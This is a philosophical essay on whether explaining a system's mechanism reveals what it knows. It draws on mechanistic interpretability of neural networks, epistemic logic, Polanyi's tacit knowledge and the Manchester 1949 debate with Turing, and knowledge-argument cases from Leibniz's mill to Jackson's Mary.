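# Whether explaining a system's mechanism tells us what the system knows

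## What does it mean to know what a system knows?

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by describing its parts, what those parts do and how they fit together. Physiologists explain the heartbeat this way, and neuroscientists hope to explain memory and vision this way. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, now try to do the same for trained neural networks. But people credit brains and networks with knowledge, which they don't do with hearts. A person knows that Paris is in France, and many people now say the same of a language model, a network that has learned to predict text. Would somebody who had explained the whole mechanism of a brain or a network thereby know what it knows?

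Philosophers asked this question about brains, using thought experiments with an imaginary observer. The question is hard partly because "knowing what a system knows" can mean two things. The observer may be able to say correctly what the system knows (attributing knowledge), or she may know the same thing herself (sharing it).

### Mechanisms, descriptions and explanations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists the three definitions of a mechanism that philosophers cite most. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition is the closest to the usage here. They define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation.

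*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses the firing of a neuron to show that mechanisms nest inside one another. When a neuron fires, channels in its membrane open and close, charged atoms flow through them, and the voltage across the membrane spikes and falls back. A researcher can treat the firing as a simple activity of one component in a larger mechanism, or explain it at the level below in terms of the channels, and both accounts are equally mechanistic.

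In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook discuss CLIP, a network that learned to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Pointing to the label as the part of the picture that mattered does not explain why CLIP relied on the writing and ignored the fruit. The mistake became easy to explain, and to predict in new cases, once researchers looked inside the network and found neurons that respond to both images and text.

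A network of this kind consists of many simple units with connections between them. Its weights are the numbers, fixed once training ends, that set how strongly one unit affects another. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, such as a picture or sentence, and they change with each input. A feature is a pattern or direction in the activations that researchers interpret as standing for something, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. To find features and circuits, researchers train probes, which are small classifiers that read some piece of information from the activations. They also make interventions, deliberately changing an internal state to see what else changes. Williams and colleagues warn that people often use "feature" both for the pattern inside the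 network and for the thing in the world that the pattern stands for. Philosophers call the pattern the vehicle and what it stands for the content.

A complete description of a system can leave its workings unexplained. Anyone with a copy of a trained network can read every weight and record every activation for any input. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that such access is "simply not possible in biological systems", and that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. A complete description of a brain exists only in stories like Frank Jackson's about Mary, a scientist who has complete physical knowledge of colour vision but has never seen a colour. A complete description of a network is a file on a disk, but the file does not show which of its numbers, often billions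 of them, work together or what they do together.

*Logic 2*, a set of notes on modal logic, distinguishes ordinary knowledge from implicit knowledge, which includes everything that follows from what a person knows. Someone who knows the axioms of a mathematical theory implicitly knows all its theorems, including the ones nobody has proved. Similarly, the owner of the file implicitly knows how the network would respond to every possible input, because the weights and the program that runs them determine its responses, though she may know almost none of those responses in the ordinary sense.

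### Facts, skills and experiences

Factual knowledge is knowledge that something is the case, for example that Paris is the capital of France. Know-how is knowledge of how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, and people show it by doing that thing. Acquaintance is direct familiarity with a thing, and philosophers argue most about familiarity with experiences, such as the taste of coffee.

Philosophers dispute the borders between these kinds of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry describes Earl Conee's view that acquaintance is a separate category, reducible neither to factual knowledge nor to know-how. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow held instead that knowing what an experience is like consists in having certain abilities, which for Lewis are the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson treat know-how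 as factual knowledge. On their account, a cyclist knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride, and she knows this under what they call a practical mode of presentation.

### Attributing and sharing

The sentence "Alice knows where the conference is" has two readings, as Stoljar explains in *The Knowledge Argument and Two Interpretations of ‘Knowing what it’s like’*. If the conference is in Rio, the sentence is true on the interrogative reading if Alice knows a fact that answers the question "where is the conference?" It is true on the free relative reading if she knows Rio itself. Alice could have read on a poster that the conference is in Rio without ever having been there, or grown up in Rio without ever hearing of the conference. Stoljar applies the distinction to "knowing what it's like to see red", which can mean knowing a fact about the experience or knowing the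 experience itself.

"The observer knows what the system knows" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that the observer can attribute knowledge to the system, by answering the question "what does the system know?", or that the observer shares that knowledge. The linguist Irene Heim noticed a related ambiguity in "John knows the capital that Fred knows," which Aloni discusses in *Concealed questions under cover*. Suppose that Fred knows the capital of Italy. The sentence may mean that John knows it too, or only that John knows which country's capital Fred can name, in which case John may not know that the capital is Rome.

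Knowing what a system knows could mean being able to name at least one thing it knows, or everything it knows. Stoljar points out that some questions call for one answer and others for all of them. Hannah knows where to buy an Italian newspaper in New York if she knows of one shop, but someone who can name only *Revolver* does not know which Beatles albums are good. Linguists still disagree about which sentences require one answer and which require all. Nobody could list everything that a brain or a large network knows, so the question worth debating is whether a researcher can identify some particular thing that it knows.

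### The argument from factivity

An observer who knows that a system knows a plain fact can know that fact too, even though attributing knowledge and sharing it look like separate achievements. This follows from factivity, the principle that nobody can know a falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* entry notes that medieval logicians already recognized this principle. Suppose the observer knows that the system knows that it is raining. Since whatever the system knows is true, the observer can infer that it is raining and so know it too.

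With K₁ for "the observer knows that", K₂ for "the system knows that" and p for any statement, the principle is:

K₁K₂p → K₁p

The proof in *Logic 2* uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. On this picture, a person knows p if p is true in every world that her information leaves open. Suppose an observer knows that a system knows p. Then the system knows p in every world that the observer's information leaves open. By factivity, whatever the system knows in a world is true in that world, so p is true in all of these worlds, and the observer therefore knows p. This knowledge is only implicit, since she might fail to draw the conclusion, though drawing it takes just one step.

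The argument is valid, but it tells the observer less than it seems to, because she must first justify its premise. To know that the system *knows* it is raining, and does not merely represent it as raining, she needs grounds for thinking that the system is right. She might have found it reliable about the weather, in which case she does learn about the rain from it. But if she checked by looking outside, studying the system told her nothing new about the rain.

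Often the observer has only a weaker premise, that someone knows whether p. *Commonly Knowing Whether* (2020) gives the case of two people who chat beside a window while a third, who cannot see out, watches them. She knows that they know whether it is sunny, but not that they know that it is sunny, because for all she can tell it is pouring. *Beyond knowing that* (2016) explains that to know whether p is to know that p or to know that not-p. From this, factivity gives the observer only "p or not-p", which she could have known without watching anyone. To conclude that someone knows that p, she also needs the premise that p is true, as in an inference that the semanticists Groenendijk and Stokhof discuss: John knows whether Mary walks; Mary walks; so John knows that Mary walks.

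Sometimes we can learn what a system knows from its behaviour. *Logic 2* works through a puzzle in which three children come in from playing outside. Each can see the others' faces but not their own, so each knows that the other two know whether they are muddy. Their mother says that at least one of them has a muddy face and asks whether they know if they are muddy. All three say no. Suppose Alice can see mud on Bob and none on Carol. If Alice's face were clean, Bob would have seen two clean faces and known immediately that he was muddy. He did not know, so Alice must be muddy. She can infer this from Bob's answer only because she understands what he could see and how he would reason from it.

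An observer may also have an answer under a description that doesn't help her. In Aloni's example, two aces lie face down and the player knows that the Ace of Spades wins. She can identify the winning card by suit but not by its position on the table, which she needs to know to pick it up. Similarly, a researcher may be able to identify a piece of a network's knowledge by location, as whatever a particular direction in the activations stands for, without being able to say what that is.

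The argument does not apply to skills. An observer who knows that a cyclist knows how to ride has not thereby learned to ride, and "how to ride" is not a statement she could come to accept as true. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that knowing how to ride involves knowing that some statement is true, she can know it theoretically, as from a textbook on balance, and still fall off. Experiences do not seem to transfer either, since knowing that a friend knows the taste of durian does not tell you what it tastes like. But Cath, in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, observes that people routinely turn to books such as *What It Is Like to Go to War*, apparently hoping to learn about experiences they have never had. If those readers are not wasting their time, words can convey something of an experience.

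A missing concept can keep someone from knowing what another person knows. Stoljar describes someone who cannot know the facts about what seeing red is like because, without the concept, she does not understand them. The same could hold for a person who has never met the concept of a quark. She may know that a physicist knows *something* about quarks, and she may repeat the physicist's sentence and trust that it is true, but she does not know what it means. To know that the physicist knows that p, she would have to understand p. She therefore lacks the premise from which factivity would let her infer p, so her case does not show that factivity fails.

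### Three steps, and a thermostat

A mechanistic explanation starts from parts and operations and need not use the word "knows". To share what the system knows, an observer has to take three further steps: from mechanism to content, from content to knowledge, and from attributing knowledge to sharing it. An old-fashioned thermostat is simple enough to illustrate each step, and its mechanism can be explained about as completely as anyone could want. It contains a strip of two metals that bends with the temperature because one metal expands more than the other as it warms. When the room cools, the strip bends until it touches a contact, which lets current flow and turns the heating on. When the room warms up, the strip pulls away and the heating goes off.

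To get from mechanism to content, the observer has to say what the bend in the thermostat's strip is about. A certain curve could mean, most obviously, that the room is below 19 degrees. It could also be about the temperature of the strip itself, which it tracks just as closely, or that of the air an inch from the wall, which it tracks nearly as closely. The physics is the same whichever the observer picks. Some theories of content would favour the room because the device is there to heat it, but an account of metals and currents can leave out what the thermostat is for.

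Even if the bend means that the room is below 19 degrees, we need a further argument to show that the thermostat knows this. The content may be false, since an ice pack against the case will bend the strip even in a heatwave. Or nothing may use the content. If someone cuts the wire to the boiler, the strip will still bend as before, but this will no longer affect the heating. Williams and colleagues report an argument by the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a state which carries information counts as a belief only if the system uses it to drive behaviour appropriate to its content. A working thermostat in an ordinary room passes that test. It also comes close to meeting a definition of knowledge that *Logic 2* discusses, on which an agent knows p, roughly, if being in its belief state implies p under normal conditions, and conditions are normal. Most people will still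 resist saying that a bent strip of metal knows anything, probably because the definition is for belief states and the bend is a poor example of one. It has only one use and doesn't combine with other states to produce new conclusions.

Even if we grant that the thermostat knows when the room is cold, we don't necessarily share its knowledge. An engineer who has only the blueprint knows that the thermostat knows whether the room is below 19 degrees, but she doesn't know whether it is. If she opens the case, finds the strip against the contact and has reason to trust the device, she knows that it knows that the room is cold. Since only truths can be known, she can then know that the room is cold too, though this doesn't tell her how the cold feels. The blueprint is something like a network's weights, and the strip's present bend is something like its activations. The comparison is imperfect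 because a network's weights also store facts from training, such as the capital of France. But for a question about the current input, a researcher who has traced the right circuit may know only that the network works out the answer, and she has to read the activations to learn which answer it reached.

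## Why did Polanyi hold that a neurologist cannot see what the subject sees?

On 27 October 1949 the philosophy department of the University of Manchester held a discussion about the mind and the computing machine. The speakers included the mathematicians Alan Turing and Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the physiologist J. Z. Young. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had moved to social studies a year earlier, argued that nobody can fully specify a mind. Jack Copeland later edited a department member's notes of the discussion as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. Over the years following the discussion, Polanyi reworked his case against thinking machines into an argument about observers. He came to hold that a physiologist could map everything that happens in a man's eyes and brain and still not see what the man sees.

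### The Manchester discussion

*Michael Polanyi* (Blum, 2010) prints the minutes of the meeting and the statement Polanyi prepared for it. He began with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Polanyi wrote that when we reflect on how we showed a statement to be undecidable, we see that it is true. We can then add it to the axioms and repeat the process without end. He concluded that a machine cannot do this because it only applies a fixed system of rules.

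Newman replied that a definite rule produces Gödel's extra statements, so a machine can produce them too. He thought it more interesting to ask whether a machine could have written Gödel's original paper. Somebody had also written objections on Polanyi's statement, in handwriting that Blum thinks could be Turing's. Polanyi had claimed that our minds escape the limits of formal languages, and the writer objected that they do not, since "otherwise we get into the paradoxes".

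Polanyi also had an argument that did not depend on Gödel. He held that marks on paper are a proof only for someone who knows what the symbols mean and accepts that the proof demonstrates something. He called this the semantic function and said that it lies outside any formal system. He told the meeting that a mind, unlike a machine, cannot be fully specified. Turing answered that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He said that it would be impossible to find the programme that someone had put into quite a simple machine, and that we are in the same position with the brain.

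Turing was right that failing to find the programme does not show that there is none. Wolfe Mays, who was at the meeting, later objected that Turing was treating the mind and the brain as one thing, whereas Polanyi had called only the mind unspecifiable. But Polanyi then has to explain how someone could specify the whole brain and leave out the mind. In the minutes, he begins to answer by asking how anyone could make a model of "seeing stereoscopically", and whether we could get from such a model to the idea of seeing in depth. Newman said that model-makers assume that some quantitative solution is possible and leave out the rest.

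### From clues to what they mean

Mullins (2023), in *Notes on Polanyi's 1954 Lecture "Rules of Rightness"*, traces how Polanyi reused his Manchester notes in a short 1951 article on cybernetics and then in the work that led to his book *Personal Knowledge* (1958). In the book, Polanyi criticised neurologists who assume that the nervous system, running automatically by the known laws of physics and chemistry, determines everything we credit to a mind. He argued that their model would make consciousness superfluous, because the nervous system would run the same way without it. Apart from this objection to automatic machinery, he wrote that someone who studies the body's contribution to thought by itself loses sight of the thought.

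In *The Structure of Consciousness*, Polanyi (1965) developed this complaint into an argument, using the example of stereoscopic photographs. A photographer takes two pictures of a scene from points a few inches apart, and a viewer sees one with each eye. She sees a single scene in depth, with solid, rounded objects. She has to see both pictures, but her attention is on the scene. In Polanyi's terms, she is focally aware of the scene and subsidiarily aware of the pictures, which serve as clues to it. Subsidiary awareness can be conscious, as her awareness of the pictures is, but she also relies on clues she could not notice if she tried, such as some sensations in her eye muscles.

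Polanyi called the scene the joint meaning of the two pictures, and said that the viewer attends *from* the pictures *to* the scene. He used "meaning" broadly, for whatever a clue bears on. For example, a blind man who has learned to use a stick no longer notices the jerks against his palm. He feels the stick touching the kerb, and that touch is what the jerks mean to him.

The clues lose this meaning when someone attends to them for their own sake. If the viewer takes the photographs out of the stereoscope and looks at them with both eyes, the depth disappears. If you say the word "table" twenty times while attending to your lips and tongue, it turns into noise. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers may be unable to keep playing.

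Polanyi then applied this to the body. We seldom attend to our eyes and nerves, but we rely on them whenever we attend to anything else. He called this reliance "indwelling". We dwell in our own bodies and, with practice, in sticks, tools and words. To a lesser degree, we can dwell in what other people do. A chess player gets to know a master's mind by replaying his games, and we know a man is in pain by seeing it in his face.

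Polanyi thought a neurophysiologist cannot see what her subject sees because he attends from the events in his brain to the things in front of him, while she looks at those events. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) held that even a complete map of everything that happens in the man's eyes and brain would not let her see what he sees. If the man watched his own nervous system in a mirror, he would see only what she sees there. Polanyi compared him to a person absorbed in the moons of Jupiter, and her to a bystander who studies the optics of the telescope. The bystander can understand the telescope as an instrument for seeing, but he doesn't see the moons.

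In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) assumed that people have experiences and asked only why a physiologist does not find them when she looks at a brain. He expressly set aside the question of how neural processes give rise to experience.

He also allowed that the physiologist can learn what the events in the brain mean, but only indirectly, by connecting them with the man's behaviour or his reports, which she understands in the ordinary way. Polanyi made a similar point about psychologists who measure how well a person's skin conducts electricity when he is about to receive a shock. The readings would be meaningless by themselves, and they interest the psychologist because she already knows they are signs of expecting pain.

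This brought him into dispute with Gilbert Ryle, whose book *The Concept of Mind* came out in the year of the Manchester meeting. Both men denied that we infer other people's thoughts from their behaviour. Ryle wrote that most intelligent performances are not clues to the workings of the mind but "are those workings". Polanyi called this absurd, and in 1962 he had compared it to saying that the word "table" is a table. The comparison is unfair because a word and a table are plainly two things, whereas Ryle claimed that a clever chess move is itself a piece of thinking and needs no hidden event behind it. Polanyi's objection is stronger when there is little behaviour to observe. For example, a man who lies still and looks at the ceiling sees something, but nothing he does at that moment amounts to seeing it.

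### Switching between the two views

Polanyi described the loss of meaning as a matter of logic. He argued in *Tacit Knowing* that while we rely on something to attend to something else, we cannot also not rely on it. This is true only within a single moment. A pianist can study his fingering in the morning and play the sonata in the evening, probably better than before. Polanyi accepted this, writing that analysing a face into its features deepens our understanding of it if we then put the features together again. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* he added that the two ways of attending, used alternately, "can jointly develop meaning", though he put the matter outside his subject.

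Some critics had already told Polanyi that the powers he described were psychological, not logical. He replied that perception can be correct or mistaken, much as an inference can, and that science depends on it. This is a fair defence of perception as a source of knowledge, but it doesn't show that looking at the clues must destroy their meaning. People recover the meaning so easily, which suggests that the loss is psychological.

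A bigger difficulty is that the neurophysiologist never had the man's view of the room, so a shift of attention cannot have taken it from her. The pianist gets the music back when he stops watching his fingers, but she does not get the man's view when she stops watching his neurons. The more obvious explanation is that his brain produces his sight and not hers, wherever she directs her attention.

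Polanyi asked why the neurologist cannot dwell in a man's neurons as she can in his facial expressions. In *The Structure of Consciousness*, he answered that nature has equipped us to read faces and gestures, and conventions allow us to understand speech, but we have no such gift for reading neurons. He treated this as a matter of degree, comparing it to how prehistoric sites invisible from the ground show up from the air. If it is a matter of degree, though, practice might change it. By Polanyi's own account, medical students struggle for weeks before they can see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. A neurophysiologist with good enough recordings might likewise learn to recognize immediately from them that the man is seeing a red ball. Polanyi said that the nervous system is always a mere object to the neurologist, but nothing in his account of how we perceive through sticks and telescopes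 rules out such learning.

The man with the mirror sees the ball and can also watch what his brain does as he sees it, so he could learn which patterns go with which sights and tell the neurologist. With his help, she might become very good at attributing knowledge to him. She would still not have his experience of the ball, so that part of Polanyi's conclusion still holds despite the objection. But Polanyi's theory of attention does little to support it, since the fact that two people have separate brains is enough to explain it.

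### What calculation can provide

Polanyi granted that someone could compute the depth of a scene from the two photographs, since slight differences between them contain all the information. Suppose that two cameras point the same way and stand a distance b apart, and that their lenses have focal length f. If the image of some object shifts by d between one picture and the other, the distance Z to the object is:

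Z = f × b / d

With cameras 6.5 centimetres apart and 50-millimetre lenses, a shift of 1 millimetre between the two photographs means the object is 3.25 metres away, and a shift of 2 millimetres means it is half that distance away. A clerk could measure the shifts with a ruler and calculate every distance in the scene without ever seeing it in depth.

Polanyi said that the result would not tell us what the things look like, and that we have to fuse the pictures if we want to remember a family party or identify a criminal. But he has in effect conceded that the clerk knows, as the viewer does by looking, that the chair is in front of the table. The clerk shares her knowledge of the room's layout and can state it, without having seen the room as she does. He lacks familiarity with how the scene looks, and perhaps the ability to recognise it. Identifying criminals is a poor example of what calculation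 cannot do, because face-recognition software now compares photographs by calculation. In Newman's terms, the quantitative solution includes the facts about the room, and "the rest" is how it looks.

Skills are a better case for Polanyi. He is best known for the idea of tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that people have without being able to put it into words, and his favourite example was riding a bicycle. Most cyclists cannot explain how they keep their balance, and some would give a wrong explanation. The physics is simple enough for a steady turn. A bicycle that leans to one side will fall unless it turns towards that side. If it moves at speed v around a curve of radius r, it accelerates inwards at v²/r, and it stays balanced at an angle of lean θ when this equals g tan θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The radius is therefore:

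r = v² / (g tan θ)

Polanyi remarked that nobody learns to ride a bicycle by taking to heart the rule for keeping balance. In his rule, the radius of the cyclist's curve is proportional to the square of her speed divided by her angle of lean, which is accurate for small angles. A cyclist who leans by 5 degrees at 5 metres per second, for example, needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At 2.5 metres per second she needs a radius of about 7 metres, because halving the speed divides the radius by four.

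To use the formula, a beginner would have to estimate her speed and lean, calculate the radius, steer into the right curve, and repeat all this a moment later when her lean had changed. The formula also leaves out how to get into the curve. An engineer could still fit a bicycle with sensors and a motor that steers it by such equations. So the beginner's trouble comes from how people learn to move. She has the rule, but she cannot apply it quickly enough or in the form her muscles need. If Lewis and Nemirow are right about experience, the neurophysiologist may likewise lack only certain abilities.

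Polanyi used the bicycle to show that we can know things we cannot tell, though someone else may be able to tell them. He reported an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not say which syllables they were. In another experiment, by Hefferline and colleagues, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. The researchers had to amplify the muscle's electrical signal a million times to detect the twitch.

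In both experiments the observer could say what the subject had learned, but the subject could not. The experimenters knew which syllables came before a shock, and they could see from the subjects' reactions that the subjects had learned the connection. Polanyi also accepted that studies of movement can identify the muscular acts that make up a skill. He added that such studies are always incomplete, and that a learner still has to find the knack of putting the movements together. The learner needs this knack to have the skill, but an observer doesn't need it only to describe what the learner knows.

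### The argument from levels

Polanyi's second argument concerns the things observed and does not depend on how anyone attends to them. He pointed out that the laws governing the parts of a thing leave a great deal open. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, but not which one a player will choose. The laws of mechanics hold for any arrangement of metal, and an engineer chooses an arrangement that makes a steam engine. Polanyi borrowed the term "boundary conditions" from physics for what the lower laws leave open, and said that a higher principle controls them, such as the player's strategy or the engine's design. If you smash the engine, the laws of mechanics still apply to the pieces, but there is no longer an engine. He inferred that we cannot define a higher principle in terms of the laws of the level below.

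Polanyi thought that living things have many such levels and that the mind is related to physiology as a strategy is to the rules of chess. He concluded that no observation of physiology can make us grasp the operations of the mind, and that the mind will never be found to interfere with the laws of physiology or physics. He added that no law of physics or chemistry describes anything as conscious, so the existence of consciousness proves that other principles are at work.

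This last step is too quick. The laws of mechanics do not mention steam engines either, yet a steam engine runs without any new force. A complete description of a system includes both the laws that govern it and the arrangement of its parts, which the laws leave open. The physiologist with the complete map knows how this particular brain is arranged. If the mind never interferes with physics, as Polanyi said, then the laws and the arrangement together account for every movement the brain produces, as far as anything does, and the mind would add nothing to the explanation.

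In *Tacit Knowing* Polanyi argued that a full physical description of one steam engine does not identify what all steam engines have in common, since they vary in size and material and some are broken. A patent can do this because it states the principles on which the engine works. He also claimed that nobody could recognise a frog from a list of its atoms' positions. This claim, however, relies on the limits of what people can take in, which he said he accepted as facts without asking where they came from. A computer could draw the frog from the list, and anyone could then recognise it, so the list contains the necessary information in a form that people cannot use.

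The example of the broken steam engine shows a little more than the need for two vocabularies, one for parts and another for wholes. According to Mullins, Polanyi held that a machine's operating principles describe how it ought to work and cannot explain why it fails. To explain a failure, we have to look for a physical cause, such as a cracked valve. The crack explains why the engine stopped, but the stopping counts as a failure only because the engine was supposed to run. A list of the positions and movements of its parts does not include this standard. The same may be true of knowledge, since anyone who says that a system is mistaken also holds it to a standard.

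Still, an observer can often find out what a machine is for by watching people use it, asking its maker or working it out from the design. Polanyi showed that a machine's purpose does not follow from the laws of mechanics, but he did not show that someone who understands the mechanism and its surroundings must remain ignorant of that purpose.

### Networks that nobody programmed

When Polanyi wrote about neural models in *Personal Knowledge*, he had in mind machines that follow explicit rules. He said such a machine can play a routine game of chess, but nobody can feed "unspecifiable skill or connoisseurship" into it. Jean Bocharova argues in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2015) that this objection does not apply to artificial neural networks that learn from examples. No programmer specifies what such a network should do in each case. Training gradually adjusts its weights,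 and it represents a dog, for example, as a pattern of activity across many units that also help to represent cats and coyotes.

One of Bocharova's examples is a network that learned to classify the sum of a sequence as odd or even. After 17,999 rounds of training it had still not learned the general rule, but after one more round it answered correctly every time. Each round changed the weights only slightly. Bocharova suggests that the finished set of weights may be a higher principle in Polanyi's sense, because it organises activity that was random before training. But she agrees with him that we lose sight of the person when we attend only to the machinery, and she finds nothing in the network like the active striving that he considered essential to a mind.

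If she is right about the weights, the higher principle is a set of numbers that anyone with the file can read, which is awkward for Polanyi. A trained network can have a skill that no human being could have written down as rules, yet the file specifies that skill completely. Turing's remark about the programme in the simple machine applies almost word for word. Polanyi's "unspecifiable" could mean that no complete specification exists, which is false of a network, or that people cannot find one they understand, which is often true. The argument with Turing moved between these two meanings, and in 1949 nobody had a system to which only one of them applied.

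*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) applies Polanyi's best-known sentence, "we know more than we can tell," to drivers who cannot explain why they chose one parking space over another. It argues that since we cannot fully explain our own decisions, it is ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of the reasoning of an AI model of similar complexity. It recommends that researchers study patterns of activity across many neurons instead of tracing single neurons and circuits.

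The quotation does not support this conclusion very well. Polanyi's sentence is about a person who knows something and cannot say what it is. The interpretability researcher is a different person, with access to the internals, and in the shock experiment the observers, but not the subject, could say what the subject had learned. Polanyi also would not have preferred patterns to single neurons on these grounds, since a researcher who studies a pattern of activity is still looking at it and not attending from it to something else.

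AI Frontiers makes a better argument, based on size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind may have to fit into a paragraph. If a paragraph could replace the model, nobody would have needed so large a model, and a summary is likely to leave out the unusual cases where the dangers often lie. This is a serious objection to trying to explain everything a network does, but a much weaker one to trying to establish one particular thing it knows. The psychologists, for example, could identify the shock syllables without explaining the rest of the subject's mind.

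## What would someone who knew every physical fact about a brain still lack?

Philosophers have imagined observers like Polanyi's neurologist, who maps a man's brain and still does not see what he sees, since at least 1714. Polanyi used her to think about attention, but other philosophers have mostly used such observers to test physicalism, the doctrine that the world is entirely physical. If someone could know everything physical about a person and still have something to learn, there might be more to the person than physics describes. The best known observer is Mary, a colour scientist who has never seen a colour. Philosophers have argued about her since 1982, and most think she lacks something. They disagree about what it is, and the answer matters to anyone who hopes to learn what a brain knows by studying how it works.

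### From the mill to the bat

In the *Monadology* (1714), Leibniz imagined a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing on one another and nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception belongs to simple substances, which have no parts, and not to machines.

Leibniz used "perception" for any state that represents many things in one, and he thought that creatures have perceptions they are not aware of. His claim is therefore broader than the later ones. If he was right, the visitor could not explain how the machine represents anything, let alone how it feels. Scholars still dispute how the argument works. Duncan, in *Leibniz’s Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, notes that some readers think it rests on the claim that mechanism cannot explain perception, while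 others think it rests on subjective unity. *Leibniz’s Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* surveys three interpretations and adds a fourth. The argument is weak if it relies on what the visitor can see. Someone who walked through an enlarged pocket calculator would see switches opening and closing but nothing that looked like addition. Yet the calculator does add, and an engineer who understood how the switches work together could explain how.

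Two centuries later, in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who can also perceive the structure of atoms (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the passage). The archangel could work out the structure of ammonia and how it would change the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it. But he could not predict what ammonia would smell like, or that it would smell at all, unless he had smelled it or somebody had told him.

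Broad's reason was that, although we can describe a motion nobody has witnessed by giving its direction and speed, nobody could form the concept of blue, or even of sky-blue, without having seen it, however many other colours she had seen. It follows that nobody could deduce beforehand which vibrations go with sky-blue. We have to observe the connection, and Broad saw nothing mysterious in this. Once we have found such a law, he wrote, we can use it to make predictions like any other. So if people who can smell told the archangel about ammonia, he could correctly tell who was smelling it, though he would know the smell only as the one that ammonia has.

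In 1958 Herbert Feigl asked what a Martian without compassion or piety could know about a crowd commemorating the armistice. He allowed that the Martian could predict everything the people would do and say, but thought it would still lack the imagery and empathy that come from having had such feelings.

In his 1974 article "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", Thomas Nagel argued that we could know every physical fact about a bat's sonar and still not know what it is like to perceive with it, because knowing that takes the bat's point of view. Physical facts about an organism, he said, are objective in the sense that creatures with very different senses can all understand them. Nagel thought his argument showed that we do not yet understand how physicalism could be true, not that it is false.

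### Fred and Mary

Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, began with Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups. If the tomatoes are shuffled out of his sight, he sorts them into the same two groups again. He explains that what other people call red is two colours to him, as different from each other as yellow is from blue. Physiologists find that his eyes do separate two groups of wavelengths within the red part of the spectrum. They could learn everything physical about Fred and still not know what his extra colour looks like. Jackson then supposed that surgeons could transplant Fred's optical system into someone else after his death. People would say that they would finally find out what he had been trying to tell them, so they cannot have known everything about him before.

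Jackson made the same point about ordinary colours with the example of Mary, a specialist in the neurophysiology of vision who lives in a black-and-white room and studies the world through a black-and-white television. She acquires all the physical information there is about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky, including which wavelengths reach the eye and how the nervous system then makes the lungs and vocal cords produce the sentence "The sky is blue". Jackson thought it obvious that she will learn something about the world and about people's experience of it when she leaves the room. He concluded that her earlier knowledge was incomplete even though she had all the physical information, so there is more to know than physical information, and physicalism is false.

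The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* explains why Mary became more famous than the archangel. A physicalist can simply insist that the archangel would know the smell of ammonia, which ends the discussion. It is harder to insist that Mary knew all along what red looks like, because she seems to find out when she leaves the room. The limits of human imagination complicate the case of the bat but not Mary's, since she is a human being looking at a tomato. Gertler's *The Knowledge Argument* (2005) points out that Mary might even experience red inside the room, for example by taking a hallucinogen. The argument still works as long as she cannot tell that this is the experience other people have when they look at tomatoes.

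Jackson complained that the physiologists do not know how Fred's experience of his extra colour differs from his other experiences. Fred knows this, and he also knows that he himself is having the experience. Other people can never know the second fact in Fred's way, whatever information they collect, because they are not Fred. Jackson thought that physicalists and their opponents should both accept this, and he did not complain that the physiologists fail to find out what it is like to *be* Fred.

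### Missing knowledge and missing facts

Jackson's word "information" can mean what somebody knows or the facts themselves, so there are two arguments here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the weaker one roughly as follows:

1. Mary has complete physical knowledge about human colour vision.
2. There is some knowledge about human colour vision that she does not have.
3. So some knowledge about human colour vision is not physical knowledge.

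The stronger argument is about facts:

1. Mary knows all the physical facts about human colour vision.
2. There are some facts about human colour vision that she does not know.
3. So there are non-physical facts about human colour vision.

The weaker argument does not entail the stronger one, because a person can lack knowledge without lacking a fact. Suppose that John is in Amsterdam but has forgotten that he is John. He knows that John is in Amsterdam but believes that he himself is in Venice. When he discovers where he is, he learns something he would express as "I am in Amsterdam". Many philosophers would say that what makes this true is just the fact that John is in Amsterdam, which he already knew. Similarly, Mary might know every fact about seeing red but not know one of them in the way that people who have seen red know it.

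Jackson tried to support the stronger conclusion in a 1995 postscript. He pointed out that we can't deduce that water covers most of the planet just from the fact that H₂O does, but we can if we also know that H₂O does what water does, such as filling the lakes and looking clear. Likewise, he argued, if physicalism is true, someone with enough physical information must be able to deduce everything about the mind. Many physicalists disagree, holding that an experience can be a physical state even if nobody could deduce from physics alone that it is.

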